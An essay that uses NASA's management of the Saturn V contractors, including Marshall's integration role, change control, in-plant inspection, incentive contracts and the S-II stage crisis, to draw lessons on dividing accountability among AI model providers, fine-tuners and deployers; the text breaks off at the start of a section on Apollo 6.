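# The Saturn V's division of responsibility among contractors as a model for AI providers, fine-tuners and deployers

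## Two chains of suppliers and the question of who answers for the whole

The Saturn V was the three-stage rocket that sent American astronauts to the Moon. NASA launched it thirteen times between 1967 and 1973. With the Apollo spacecraft on top, it stood 363 feet (111 metres) high and weighed about 2,800 tonnes, roughly nine-tenths of it propellant. In his foreword to Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), William Lucas, a later director of the NASA centre that developed the rocket, cited an estimate that 20,000 firms and 300,000 people worked on it.

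Many AI products now come from several firms. One trains a large general-purpose model, another adapts it, and a third deploys it. When the product does harm, it is often unclear which firm should have prevented it. The Saturn V's builders faced the same problem, because several large firms each made a part and someone had to answer for the whole rocket. Whether their arrangement can guide AI firms depends a good deal on who held that responsibility.

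### Who built the Saturn V, and who integrated it

Four companies supplied the main sections. The heights and flight figures come from NASA's *Launch Vehicles*, a guide from before the first Moon landing.

| Part | Contractor | Height | Job in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage (S-IC) | Boeing | 42 m | Lifts the whole vehicle to about 61 km and 9,700 km/h |
| Second stage (S-II) | North American Aviation | 25 m | Carries the third stage and spacecraft to about 190 km and over 22,500 km/h |
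| Third stage (S-IVB) | Douglas Aircraft | 18 m | Reaches Earth orbit, then restarts and heads for the Moon |
| Instrument unit | IBM | 0.9 m | Houses guidance, control, tracking and communications equipment |

The actual division of work was messier. Rocketdyne, a division of North American, made the main engines for all three stages, so the five engines on Boeing's first stage came from another contractor. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, rather than IBM, developed the guidance system and designed the instrument unit around it. NASA named IBM prime contractor for the unit in February 1964, and the company took over gradually. On the smaller Saturn IB, which carried essentially the same unit, the government supplied 80 percent of the hardware for the first unit and only 10 percent by the fifth, according to Bilstein.

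Each section of the Saturn V had its own prime contractor, a firm that contracted directly with the customer, NASA. No firm was prime contractor for the whole rocket. Popular accounts often suggest otherwise. In a press release for the thirtieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, Boeing (1999) said it had "integrated the 363-foot vehicle overall". HeraldNet's *To the moon Boeing's expertise boosted U.S. into space* goes further and says NASA chose Boeing to manage the Apollo programme after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

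Wernher von Braun, who directed Marshall, remembered it differently. In his account in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, "systems engineering and overall responsibility" for the Saturn V went to Marshall. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) likewise treats joining the stages and instrument unit into one vehicle as a problem for NASA and Marshall to solve. Marshall was the integrator, the body responsible for making separately built parts work together. Boeing did help, but even the man HeraldNet quotes describes 1,500 Boeing engineers and executives sent to *assist* NASA, which does not imply that Boeing was responsible for the result.

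Marshall's responsibility was also limited to the launch vehicle, which was one part of a Moon mission. The 363-foot height in Boeing's release includes the spacecraft, which belonged to another NASA centre, in Houston.

Von Braun gave two reasons for splitting the work. The entire aerospace industry wanted the contract, and giving "the entire plum" to one company would have left all the others unhappy. More importantly to him, the rocket needed the industry's best engineers and managers, and several contracts would bring in more of them than one would. Neither reason concerned safety, and the split may have made safety harder to achieve because each boundary between companies added a place where misunderstandings could occur.

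The split was workable, or at least less rash than it sounds, because NASA was itself technically competent. *Power to Explore* (NASA, 2023), a history of Marshall, says the centre's engineers came from an Army organisation that had designed and built the first 17 Redstone missiles in its own shops before it trained Chrysler to take over. By the Saturn V years, about 90 percent of Marshall's budget went to industry, on von Braun's figures, but the centre was buying work that its engineers knew from practice.

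### The AI chain

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The hospital bought the assistant from a small software firm. The firm could not afford to train a large model from scratch, so it started with a base model, a general-purpose system that a large laboratory had already trained on a vast amount of text. The firm then trained this model further on records of past triage decisions, a step called fine-tuning. The laboratory is the model provider, the software firm is the fine-tuner, and the hospital is the deployer.

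The hospital is invented, but arrangements like it are common. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) includes nearly the same example, a healthcare app developer that fine-tunes another organisation's language model. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published by the software industry's trade association, BSA, describes similar three-company arrangements.

Real chains are larger and less orderly. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define the chain as a network of organisations whose links matter to developing or deploying AI, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and investors. Starting from 36 model providers, they gathered over 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. A company can be upstream of another in one relationship and downstream of it in the next, and data from a model's users often flows back to improve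 it.

One firm may also hold several roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report from NTIA, notes that deployers sometimes do the fine-tuning themselves. The hospital could drop the software firm and have its own staff fine-tune the model. Writers also use different terms for these roles. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the adapting firm the "deployer" and the hospital the "user". "Provider" also has a specific legal meaning in the EU AI Act.

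Who can alter, repair or withdraw a model depends on how the software firm gets access to it. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set by training. Some laboratories let anyone download the weights. The software firm then keeps a copy on its own machines and can alter it freely, and the laboratory cannot repair that copy or take it back. Other laboratories keep the weights and sell access over the internet. The software firm may still be able to fine-tune the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which the laboratory supplies the base model and the computers for fine-tuning, the downstream firm supplies data and expertise, and customers use the product as a hosted service.

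In the hosted case, the software firm sells a product whose main component it has never possessed and can suddenly lose. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The cut-off disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.

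Knowledge is spread along the chain much as control is. Reed and colleagues observe that the original developer knows its model's limits and failure modes but not how others will use it. The adapting firm is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it customises the model for the settings where harm occurs. The user knows the setting best but may never hear about weaknesses found further up the chain. In the hospital's case, the laboratory might know that the base model misreads negations in long notes. The software firm might know that its training records contained few children, and only the hospital would know that its night shift has come to rely on the ranking. Some dangers arise only from the combination, so no single party has a warning to pass on. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly notes that each actor controls different components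 and that none need have a view of the entire chain.

The contracts are also arranged differently. Boeing, North American, Douglas and IBM all dealt directly with one customer, NASA. In the AI chain, the laboratory sells to the software firm, which sells to the hospital, so the laboratory may have no contract with the hospital and may not know that it exists.

### Accountability, liability and technical responsibility

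Suppose the assistant places a man with chest pain at the back of the queue, and he dies. Technical responsibility lies with whoever's work produced the error. Fine-tuning may have made the base model less cautious, or the hospital may have entered its records in a format that nobody had tested. Accountability is the duty to explain the failure, put it right and bear its consequences, and it can fall on a party that made no technical mistake. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm.

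The party at fault and the party who answers to the customer can be different. A newsletter article, *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*, compares the situation to a newly built house with dangerous wiring. The electrician made the mistake, but the homeowner goes to the general contractor, who can then pursue the electrician. This is sensible as long as the contractor has some leverage over the electrician, but in AI the contractor often has none over its supplier. Loeb & Loeb's legal note *60 seconds on tech sourcing key considerations for multivendor AI solutions* (2026) warns customers that a prime contractor often cannot pass strict data, compliance and audit obligations on to the model provider it depends on.

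*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), by contrast, argues that a record showing that a downstream company owns the deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. This seems fair to the software firm, but it is less help to the dead man's family, because the hospital, the software firm and the laboratory could each blame a layer that someone else controls.

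Reed and colleagues adopt an idea from earlier legal work, that accountability makes sense only where the responsible body both knows the risk and can control it. Marshall came close to meeting both conditions for its rocket, but nobody in the hospital's chain does. Their own proposal leaves the main responsibility with the regulated user, here the hospital, and gives the upstream firms a share according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems the right direction, though the proposal is clearer about how to divide responsibility than about who will discover a fault that no one's share covers.

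### Comparisons already in use

Nobody appears to have proposed the Saturn V's division of work among contractors as a model for AI. The closest is a 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, which draws on the programme's step-by-step test flights and its separate evaluators with the power to halt progress. It does not discuss how to divide responsibility among suppliers.

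Aviation has supplied more lessons for AI. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies lessons from the safety engineering of systems such as aircraft flight control. Davis and colleagues look at system integration audits, which aerospace has used since the 1960s to check whether components work properly together. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and related work and kept 58 that made integration central. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or sketched an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite a count in which over 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system.

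Their opening example should temper enthusiasm for aerospace as a model. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Davis and colleagues count failures of integration among the primary causes. The manufacturer answered for the whole aircraft and the industry had mandatory audits, so having an integrator does not ensure that integration is done well.

Writers on AI more often draw comparisons with manufacturing. Reed and colleagues adopt a comparison with the supply chains of an original equipment manufacturer, such as a carmaker that assembles parts from many suppliers. Another common model is cloud computing, where the cloud company and its customer divide security duties. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes groups of organisations that each keep control of the component they offer as a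 service, while a few cloud companies serve millions of customers. Percy and Garcez suggest drawing ideas from communication networks and finance, including licences for suppliers and independent safety bodies.

A carmaker can choose its suppliers and set their specifications, while a large cloud company mostly sets terms for its customers. On the Saturn V, the buyer integrated the contractors' work itself and had the engineers and money to do so. None of the usual comparisons includes a party in quite that position.

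### Five questions for any chain

How much the missing buyer-integrator matters will vary with the case. Five questions help to find out.

1. Who answers for the whole? For the Saturn V launch vehicle it was Marshall. For the triage assistant there are three candidates, and each of them lacks either knowledge or control.

2. Can the parties specify and test the interfaces? An interface is any point where one party's part meets another's, whether a ring of bolts, an electrical connector or an agreed procedure. Rocket engineers could write down what each side had to provide, in what they called an interface control document. The software firm can do the same for the format of the messages it exchanges with the base model. It cannot list in advance everything the model might do with whatever a tired nurse types.

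3. Who approves changes? If the laboratory updates a hosted model, the triage assistant may behave differently the next morning. *AI Supply Chains* gives a flawed model update as an example of a failure that can spread to countless products downstream. It matters whether the software firm gets notice and time to test, and whether it can refuse.

4. Who may inspect the suppliers? Marshall kept its own staff in the contractors' plants. The hospital will do well to get documents: Loeb & Loeb advise customers to seek, at a minimum, good-faith efforts by their contracting partner to enforce its audit rights, or else whatever reports the model providers make available.

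5. Who bears the consequences of failure? In triage the patient bears them first. After that it is a question of how much of the loss travels back up the chain, and whether it reaches a party that could have prevented the harm.

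## How Marshall integrated the Saturn V

Marshall's engineers knew how to build rockets long before they knew how to manage a programme as large as the Saturn V. When they moved from the Army to NASA in 1960, the centre consisted mainly of laboratories, and von Braun and the laboratory chiefs settled most technical questions by talking until they agreed. A separate Saturn Systems Office handled money and dealings with Washington. According to Bilstein, it had 154 people in the spring of 1963, when a single laboratory had several hundred. This arrangement worked for the early Saturn I because Marshall built the first stage in its own shops. The Saturn V was too big a project for those shops, and its contractors worked as far apart as California and Louisiana.

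Marshall was already spending most of its money in industry. *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter of Dunar and Waring's *Power to Explore* (1999), puts procurement at $315.5 million of a $377 million budget in 1961 and $949.7 million of $1.07 billion in 1963. The share rose only from about 84 percent to 89 percent, close to the 90 percent that von Braun gave, but the sum tripled, and many more companies now had to make their work fit together.

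On 1 September 1963, as part of a wider NASA reorganisation, von Braun divided the centre into two branches of equal rank, whose heads both reported to him. Research and Development Operations held the laboratories, while Industrial Operations held the offices that managed contractors, with one for the Saturn I and IB, one for the Saturn V and one for engines. This was a demotion for the laboratory chiefs. Von Braun had prepared them a year earlier with a three-page memo on the new authority of project managers, in which he remarked that in the past "such a paper was needless".

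### Laboratories and project offices

Industrial Operations could hold a contractor to a deadline, but it needed the laboratories to tell whether a weld was sound. Von Braun kept the laboratories' knowledge current by leaving some design and construction at Marshall, so that his engineers still had "dirty hands". Marshall also made contractors bring hardware to Huntsville for testing, even when they had already tested it. Two of the laboratories existed largely to check the work of contractors and the other laboratories.

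Marshall learned what things should cost by building prototypes. Karl Heimburg, who ran the Test Laboratory, recalled that when companies asked three times the proper price, Marshall replied that it would make the item itself, a threat few customers can credibly make.

The laboratories also had a custom called automatic responsibility, under which each one answered for problems in its speciality, whether or not it had formal authority over the work. This helps with faults that fall between companies, because a contract covers only the tasks that somebody thought of in advance. Marshall's electrical engineers were responsible for an electrical fault regardless of whose wires were involved. The evidence comes mostly from Marshall veterans' memories of their own work, so the custom probably worked less reliably than they suggest. It also requires a large staff with time to look for problems.

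Laboratory engineers wanted the job done thoroughly and cared little about cost, while the project offices had budgets and deadlines. Dunar and Waring describe the result as a system of checks and balances. Lee James, who managed the Saturn I and Saturn V programmes at different times, told them that boards of laboratory experts judged whether each proposed innovation was necessary. He also remembered von Braun telling him, about arguments with the laboratories, "I am on their side."

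In 1964 von Braun and his deputy, Eberhard Rees, assured NASA headquarters that the project manager was "definitely in the driver's seat" on project management. A top manager in the Saturn V office wrote in the margin of the minutes, "Wouldn't it be good if this were so!" Some months later von Braun issued a directive defining the authority of Industrial Operations. Perhaps he meant the laboratories to prevail on hardware and the project offices on contracts, but people below him could not always tell. An observer in the Saturn V office told Bilstein that stage managers got help from the laboratories by plain harassment.

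Arthur Rudolph ran the Saturn V office, where each stage had a manager who dealt with its contractor. Rudolph also appointed managers for matters that affected the whole rocket, such as testing, reliability and systems engineering, and gave them the same rank as the stage managers. Other programme offices at Marshall tended to favour the people in charge of hardware.

Mack Shettles, who worked for Rudolph, described one such problem in an interview with Bilstein (University of Alabama in Huntsville, *Shettles, Mack*). The engineers responsible for the first and third stages had fitted different instruments for their test firings, so nobody could compare the thrust measurements. Both stage managers were doing what they thought best, and neither had any reason to consider the other's stage. Nothing was wrong with either stage, so inspecting one alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Someone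 without a stage of his own had to notice it and get the managers to agree.

### Following one change

At the start of the programme, Marshall, its contractors and the other NASA centres drew up interface control documents. These drawings and written instructions marked where each party's responsibility ended. A document for the joint between Douglas's third stage and IBM's instrument unit, for example, might give the position of each bolt hole and connector, the signal on each pin, and the order in which technicians were to make and test the connections.

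Once the parties had agreed on a document, none of them could change it without the others' consent. If Douglas moved a connector without IBM's consent, a cable that IBM was already building to the agreed dimensions might no longer reach. A software firm that builds on a hosted base model faces the same risk, but it usually can't veto the provider's changes.

The documents came in two levels. Level A covered interfaces between the work of different NASA centres, and Level B covered interfaces between items from different contractors. The level also determined who could approve a change. Suppose Douglas wants to replace a valve in the third stage.

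1. Douglas writes an engineering change proposal, which describes the change against the currently approved design. Its engineers consult the interface documents to see whom the new valve might affect, and they can warn those people before the proposal goes any further.

2. If the valve fits the same space, responds to the same signals and affects nothing outside the stage, a change board at project level in Marshall can decide. This is the level of the office that manages the third stage.

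3. If the valve needs a different signal from the computer in IBM's instrument unit, the proposal goes up to the programme level, Level B. A board there can consider both contractors' work.

4. If the launch crew will also need new equipment to test the valve, the change reaches into the work of the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. It then goes to an inter-centre coordination panel, at Level A. NASA had eight of these panels, staffed by technical people from the centres, for subjects such as electrical systems, crew safety and launch operations.

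5. If the panel cannot agree, the Panel Review Board decides. The Apollo Program Director at NASA headquarters chaired it, and its decisions went back down through the centres and programme offices.

NASA had simplified this system from Air Force manuals. The boards weighed cost and delay as well as engineering, and tried to settle each matter at the lowest level possible. Marshall's policy was to approve only mandatory changes, so a valve that worked would not be replaced just because a better one was available.

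The process is weakest near the beginning, when somebody has to recognise that a change affects more than one stage. If Douglas and the Marshall office that managed its stage both missed the effect on the instrument unit, the project-level board could approve the valve in good faith without anyone asking IBM. The interface documents made this mistake less likely, but only for the effects they described.

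After approving a change, Marshall had to tell everyone it affected and check that they had acted on it. Because several rockets were under construction at once, Marshall also had to decide which would be the first to carry the change. Shettles said that when Houston reported that the Apollo spacecraft was getting heavier, the first Saturn V was too far along to alter, so engineers looked for the extra lifting capacity in later vehicles, perhaps by using a different material or increasing the engines' thrust. The Saturn V rockets therefore differed slightly from one another, and Marshall needed an exact record of each one that arrived at the launch site.

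Marshall also wanted traceability, the ability to follow a failed part or material back to its origin. If a fitting cracked during a test, engineers could find out where the metal had come from and which other stages contained metal from the same batch.

Much of the technical argument took place before a proposal reached a change board. In 1960 Oswald Lange, then head of the Saturn Systems Office, set up working groups where Marshall's engineers and contractors' representatives worked on problems between stages. A senior laboratory engineer chaired each group. The groups could recommend solutions, but the boards made the decisions.

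Marshall also held formal reviews. At critical design reviews, senior engineers and managers examined a stage's design, and at flight readiness reviews they considered whether the hardware was fit to fly. From late 1964 Marshall also met each contractor every quarter to go over its management and technical progress. Rudolph reviewed the whole rocket once a month. He disliked frequent meetings, so he made these very long, and staff joked that they ran into the small hours.

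This was easier because NASA had kept some of the interfaces simple. Dunar and Waring say that joining the spacecraft to the rocket was mainly a matter of connecting wires and bolts, and that Houston and Huntsville argued mostly about weight. This simplicity was partly deliberate. In 1962 von Braun backed lunar orbit rendezvous, the plan in which a small landing craft separates from its mother ship near the Moon, partly because it offered the "cleanest managerial interfaces" between centres and contractors. Fine-tuners have less scope to simplify interfaces because they alter the weights that the laboratory trained, which leaves no clear boundary between the two firms' work.

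### Marshall's people in the plants

To make sure contractors built what the agreed documents specified, Marshall put a resident manager in each major contractor's plant, with a small staff of engineers and contract specialists. The resident manager reported daily to the project manager in Huntsville and could make some decisions on the spot, including commitments on behalf of other Marshall offices. Dunar and Waring say that up to a tenth of the centre's workforce served in the resident offices. At Marshall's peak of 7,740 employees, that would have been more than 700 people.

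NASA called this close inspection "contractor penetration". Marshall's specialists watched the manufacturing, discussed problems with the contractor's engineers and sometimes knew more about the product than the company's management. The practice extended to the contractor's dealings with its subcontractors. When Marshall took over the contract for another rocket, Centaur, from the Air Force, it assigned 140 officials where the Air Force had used eight.

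Headquarters sometimes thought this was excessive. When James Webb, the head of NASA, visited Huntsville, Marshall's engineers explained why they did not take contractors on trust by showing him a rag they had found inside a rocket engine.

Marshall's inspection coverage was less complete than these stories suggest. In some plants Marshall relied on the Department of Defense for quality control, and it strengthened its own inspection of purchased parts only in the mid-1960s. Close inspection also missed some faults. In July 1964 a weld failed on a third-stage structure that Douglas was using for tests, and the whole structure was lost. Marshall then made Douglas change its welding method in certain areas and approved tighter weld inspection, because it judged the existing procedures rather weak. It would have been better to recognize that weakness before the weld failed, but discovering it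 in a test did much less harm than discovering it in flight would have.

Marshall's power over contractors extended beyond welding to how they were organised. In Bilstein's account, Douglas had never organised itself around the Saturn project. Its Sacramento test site belonged to the engineering and manufacturing divisions and had ties to Douglas sites in Santa Monica and Huntington Beach. No one person could coordinate the work when a major test was due. Lee James told a NASA review in November 1964 how Marshall had responded: "We forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity."

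The site now reported directly to Douglas's senior management. Marshall helped choose its new director, who had been deputy director of Douglas's Saturn programme. Marshall also strengthened its own resident office at Douglas and appointed a new manager from over 90 applicants. The new manager took an $8,500 pay cut to do the job.

Marshall also coordinated its own programmes. The Douglas stage flew on both the Saturn V and the smaller Saturn IB, so the company might have received conflicting instructions from the two programmes. James said Douglas should "not see two faces at Marshall", and Marshall made the Saturn IB's stage manager deputy to his Saturn V counterpart.

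He said that Douglas was a good organisation once it got going, and that Marshall could trust it with later stages after the first had shipped. Most of the pressure came early in the programme. The main exception was the second stage, whose troubles lasted much longer.

The hospital in the triage example probably could not order a large AI laboratory to reorganise one of its departments. Marshall had money and engineers, and Douglas could not easily replace it as a customer.

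### A name on every chart

Resident offices, contractors and laboratories sent in far more information than one manager could read. Rudolph had the essentials put on charts around the walls of the Program Control Center in Huntsville. Matching rooms at NASA headquarters, the other centres and the main contractors used the same symbols, so a visitor could read the charts in any of them. Rudolph was strict about the symbols and complained when people drew triangles upside down.

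He also insisted that every chart carry the name of a person, not just an office. The named person, who might be a branch chief or an ordinary engineer, had to collect and verify the data and answer questions about them. If nobody in a meeting could explain a delay, someone telephoned that person. Notebooks behind the charts listed the people responsible for each major system at Marshall, the other centres and the contractors. If a valve failed, Rudolph's staff could ring the people who dealt with it to find out why, without going through the office managers.

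For serious problems the charts also listed what Rudolph called points of commitment, the people in each organisation who could commit it to a solution. Shettles recalled long and tedious arguments about what the phrase meant. Some staff thought only the head of an organisation could commit it to anything. Rudolph wanted the charts to list whoever could settle the matter, and for many problems that was somebody lower down.

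Attaching a name to the data did not guarantee its accuracy. For several years contractors also fed data into a computerised scheduling system called PERT, which summarised 90,000 events around the country and identified the sequence of tasks most likely to delay a launch. Shettles said people could easily defeat it. If a task estimated at sixteen weeks showed up as a problem, someone changed the estimate to six, and the next printout no longer showed the problem. He suspected contractors of doing this, and Marshall's own resident offices of sometimes going along with it. He also conceded that a shorter estimate might reflect an honest new plan, and that nobody could tell the difference without redoing the analysis.

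Resident inspectors learn a great deal from years in a supplier's plant, but if his suspicion was right, they also come to share the supplier's interest in a schedule that looks healthy.

Marshall dropped PERT around the time of the first Saturn V launch in 1967. Bilstein found managers in 1973 who still counted it among their most useful systems, but Shettles said he had never met a management idea that sounded better and worked worse. He preferred simple bar charts and people who compared them. If one report gave a completion date for a tank bulkhead and another described an unsolved welding problem with it, someone telephoned to ask how both could be right.

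### What a contractor could lose

Most Saturn contracts began as cost-plus-fixed-fee. NASA reimbursed the contractor's allowable costs and paid a set fee as profit, whatever the final cost. This made sense while nobody knew how hard the work would be, because a company would have either refused a fixed price or set one high enough to cover anything that might go wrong.

By 1966, with much of the development done, Marshall had moved most of the contracts to a cost-plus-incentive-fee basis. IBM's contract for the instrument unit had been of this kind from the start. The two sides agreed a target cost and a target fee. If the contractor spent less than the target, its fee went up by a set share of the saving, and if it spent more, the fee went down. Delivery dates and performance could also move the fee. For cost alone, the rule is:

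fee = target fee + share × (target cost − actual cost)

The contract also set a minimum and a maximum fee. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any Saturn contract. They assume a target cost of $100 million, a target fee of $6 million, a contractor's share of 20 percent, and a fee range of $2 million to $10 million.

| Actual cost | Fee if fixed | Fee with incentive | NASA pays with incentive |
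|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $6 million | $8 million | $98 million |
| $100 million | $6 million | $6 million | $106 million |
| $110 million | $6 million | $4 million | $114 million |
| $150 million | $6 million | $2 million | $152 million |

In the last row, the formula gives a fee of minus $4 million, so the contractor receives the minimum fee instead. It still makes a profit despite overspending by half. It loses $4 million of its fee, and NASA pays the extra $50 million.

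The actual figures for Boeing's first-stage contract, given in the US General Accounting Office audit *Overstatement Of Contract Target Cost For First Stage Of Saturn V*, follow a similar pattern. The contract began in January 1963 with a fixed fee and a price of about $419 million. By the time NASA converted it to an incentive contract in December 1965, Boeing had already incurred about $418 million in costs, and it kept a fixed fee of $21.7 million for that period. The incentive covered only the remaining work. By August 1970 the contract was worth about $1 billion, including fixed and target fees of about $59 million. At most about $37 million of the expected fees was therefore ever at risk, under 4 percent of the price.

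Losing fee was a weak penalty for technical failure, though a contractor could also lose follow-on orders, its reputation or, as Douglas found, some of its freedom to run its own affairs. NASA, and through it the taxpayer, bore most of the financial risk, and the astronauts risked their lives.

Incentive fees also gave contractors a reason to negotiate a high target cost. In the illustrative contract, suppose the work should cost $95 million but the contractor persuades NASA to accept a target of $100 million. If it then spends $95 million, it collects an extra $1 million for coming in under the target, even though the work cost no less than it should have.

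When GAO's auditors noticed that Boeing's costs were well below target, they examined about a third of the $272 million Boeing had proposed for materials. They concluded that the target was about $2.6 million too high, and that this had raised the fee Boeing could earn by about $695,000. Boeing had included 74 fuel ducts when its records showed a need for 67. It had priced a set of valves at about $5,300 each after agreeing on $4,100 with the supplier. It had allowed about $20,800 each for small rocket motors, although it had recently agreed to pay the same supplier about $13,000 each for motors of the same type.

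Boeing rejected most of GAO's findings. It said it had negotiated the later part of the contract in two phases and settled the costs in August 1966, so prices it learned afterwards did not count. That argument applied to about $754,000 of the alleged overstatement. GAO replied that in November Boeing had certified, without qualification, that its figures were current. NASA generally agreed with the auditors and promised to look at the costs they had not covered. NASA did defend six extra valves on Boeing's list as a precaution in case one of two suppliers failed to produce a satisfactory design.

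The overstatement was small, about half a percent of a target cost of more than $500 million, although the auditors had not looked at labour or overheads. The pricing of the rocket motors is more troubling than the total. NASA's price analyst had checked Boeing's figure against the supplier's quotation, but GAO found no sign that he knew what Boeing had paid for the earlier motors. NASA replied that it had been "generally aware" of lower prices on the earlier orders and had expected the later ones to cost more. Boeing had the relevant purchase order in its files, and Marshall had people in Boeing's plant. Heimburg's laboratories may well have known what a part should cost, but that knowledge did not reliably reach the person checking the price.

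### The contractors' complaints and Rees's warning

Many of the contractors had worked for the Air Force, which supervised them less closely. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*, a later version of Bilstein's account, quotes a senior contractor executive complaining that Marshall watched his people one on one, whereas the Air Force was "not in your pants all the time". Many contractors felt that a customer who had signed a contract should let them do the work without interference. Boeing had been building aircraft for decades and believed it knew how to display a schedule, so having to use Rudolph's chart format caused irritation too.

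Rees accepted that surveillance was a sensitive subject, but said that light supervision had not always worked, so Marshall had found it necessary to watch contractors almost daily. How closely it watched depended on how difficult and novel the work was, and on how much Marshall itself knew about it. He said contractors' resentment faded early in the programme as they came to see the benefits.

That last claim comes from the customer, and contractors who wanted more NASA business had good reason to stop complaining openly. Rees's main argument is stronger, because Douglas's muddle at Sacramento and its failed weld were real problems, and in both cases Marshall knew enough to insist on a remedy.

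Marshall supervised contractors such as Douglas but resisted similar supervision from NASA headquarters. Headquarters hired a company called BellComm to help it monitor the centres' technical work. Marshall and Houston both objected, partly because BellComm would see other companies' confidential information and partly because it duplicated skills they already had. Von Braun complained of "petty supervision" from Washington. The headquarters official who defended the contract called it "good insurance", and Marshall justified its own resident offices in roughly the same way.

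The more serious objection to Marshall's methods was their cost, and Rees raised it himself. He called configuration control "extremely fruitful" given the enormous expense of the programme and the consequences of failure. But he warned that the same level of control "could have been prohibitively expensive" for a programme with less money. Bilstein adds that Marshall's managers had learned to ask whether the information they demanded from contractors was worth having and whether anyone used it.

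Rees was speaking of configuration control, but the rest of the system was also expensive. According to Dunar and Waring, testing took half of the Saturn project's total cost in labour and materials. Marshall could also pay for two designs of a critical part and choose the better one. Robert Marshall, a propulsion engineer at the centre, recalled that "we threw money at problems" because the schedule and the performance were fixed and only the money could vary.

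A poorer programme should still keep some of these methods. When outside researchers criticised Marshall's management techniques as expensive, Shettles's office agreed about PERT and advised against using it again, but defended configuration control and ground testing as worth the money. William Lucas, who later directed the centre, thought that Marshall might have overdone testing on the Saturn but that NASA had done too little on everything since, and he called the cuts one of its costliest mistakes. A small AI firm could put a name on each chart and write down its interfaces, but it could not afford 140 inspectors, and a supplier with thousands of customers would be unlikely to let them in.

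Marshall soon lost these advantages. Its later projects had fixed budgets, so it had to extend schedules and accept lower performance.

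## The S-II stage and Apollo 6: a failing supplier, a wiring error and a fault of the whole rocket

In December 1965 Rees warned that the first Moon landing might slip past the end of the decade, even though Marshall still had its large budget, its laboratories and its people in the contractors' plants. His main example was the S-II, the Saturn V's second stage, which North American was building in California.

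The problems with the S-II and with the Saturn V's second flight, Apollo 6, fall into three kinds. In a component failure, one part is defective or late, and the firm that makes it can usually fix the problem, though it may need pushing. In an interface failure, the parts work but somebody has connected them wrongly. In a whole-system failure, every part meets its specification and every connection is correct, but the combination still fails. No contract covers a whole-system failure unless someone is responsible for the whole rocket. On Apollo 6, in April 1968, all three kinds occurred within about five minutes.

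### A stage "out of control"

North American had taken on a demanding design. The S-II burned liquid hydrogen, and its tanks made up only slightly more than 3 percent of its fuelled weight. The hydrogen and oxygen tanks shared a wall, which saved about four tonnes but was much larger than any such wall before it. Some welds ran more than 31 metres around the stage, and at certain joints the edges had to meet within a third of a millimetre. Bilstein describes an early attempt to weld two cylinders together, in which the remaining section ballooned out of shape when the job was 80 percent complete.

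In June 1964, well before the crisis, Marshall's staff discovered that North American had not fully qualified the insulation for the first three flight stages. According to a memo, this was "quite a shock" to the company's management and to Marshall, whose policy of contractor penetration should have made such surprises rare. That October, the first completed bottom section of an oxygen tank burst along a hand-repaired weld during a pressure test.

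In the spring of 1965, von Braun and Samuel Phillips, the Apollo Program Director at NASA headquarters, tried to recover time by cancelling the S-II stage intended for vibration tests and assigning those tests to the stage intended for strength tests. On 29 September the strength-test stage broke apart on its stand. It failed at 144 percent of limit load, which is the greatest load engineers expected in service, so the accident did not by itself prove the design unsound. But NASA had also needed that stage for the vibration tests, and now had to borrow another S-II stage, the S-II-T, for them.

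The following month, Edmund O'Connor, who ran Industrial Operations at Marshall, wrote in a briefing for von Braun that "the S-II program is out of control." Phillips took a team to North American in November and sent his findings to the company's president, Lee Atwood, on 19 December. The *Phillips Report* (1965) covered both the S-II and the Apollo spacecraft, because the same division of North American built them. It recorded that the company's estimate for ten S-II stages had more than tripled, and that the company had rescheduled one S-II test article five times, delaying it by more than a year in total.

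The report's explanation was mostly organisational. Each department at North American defined its own job, schedule and budget, and the programme managers did not control the interfaces between departments. The company therefore had the same problem among its departments that Marshall was meant to solve among contractors. A programme manager directly controlled less than half the labour on his programme. When work fell behind, people changed the plan to match. NASA's inspectors were also finding large numbers of faults that the company's own inspectors had missed.

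Phillips wrote that NASA did not intend "to dictate solutions", and that the company should take more initiative and stop expecting step-by-step direction. The disclaimer was partly a formality. O'Connor had already told headquarters that Marshall had "caused changes to be made in management", and in October von Braun had got Atwood to promise a new head for the S-II programme and a senior executive to watch over it. The company chose Robert Greer, a retired Air Force general, who took charge in January 1966 and kept his predecessor as his deputy. Greer held a 45-minute meeting every morning and invited people from well down the hierarchy, so that planners and assembly-line engineers could criticise each other's work directly.

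NASA's financial threats were weaker. It postponed moving the S-II to an incentive contract until the programme was under control, so no formula yet tied the contractor's fee to the stage's cost, although its overruns were among the worst. Despite the overspending, Rudolph paid for overtime, extra staff and more development work, which could help fix the welding in a way that a fine could not.

Rees considered replacing North American. The government owned most of the S-II factory and could have handed it to another firm, though he admitted this would cause serious disruption. He found it "just unbearable" to deal with a failing contractor that had the government "tightly over a barrel". Marshall had forced Douglas to reorganise a test site, but its power over North American was limited because nobody else could deliver the stage in time.

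### A gauge that did not move

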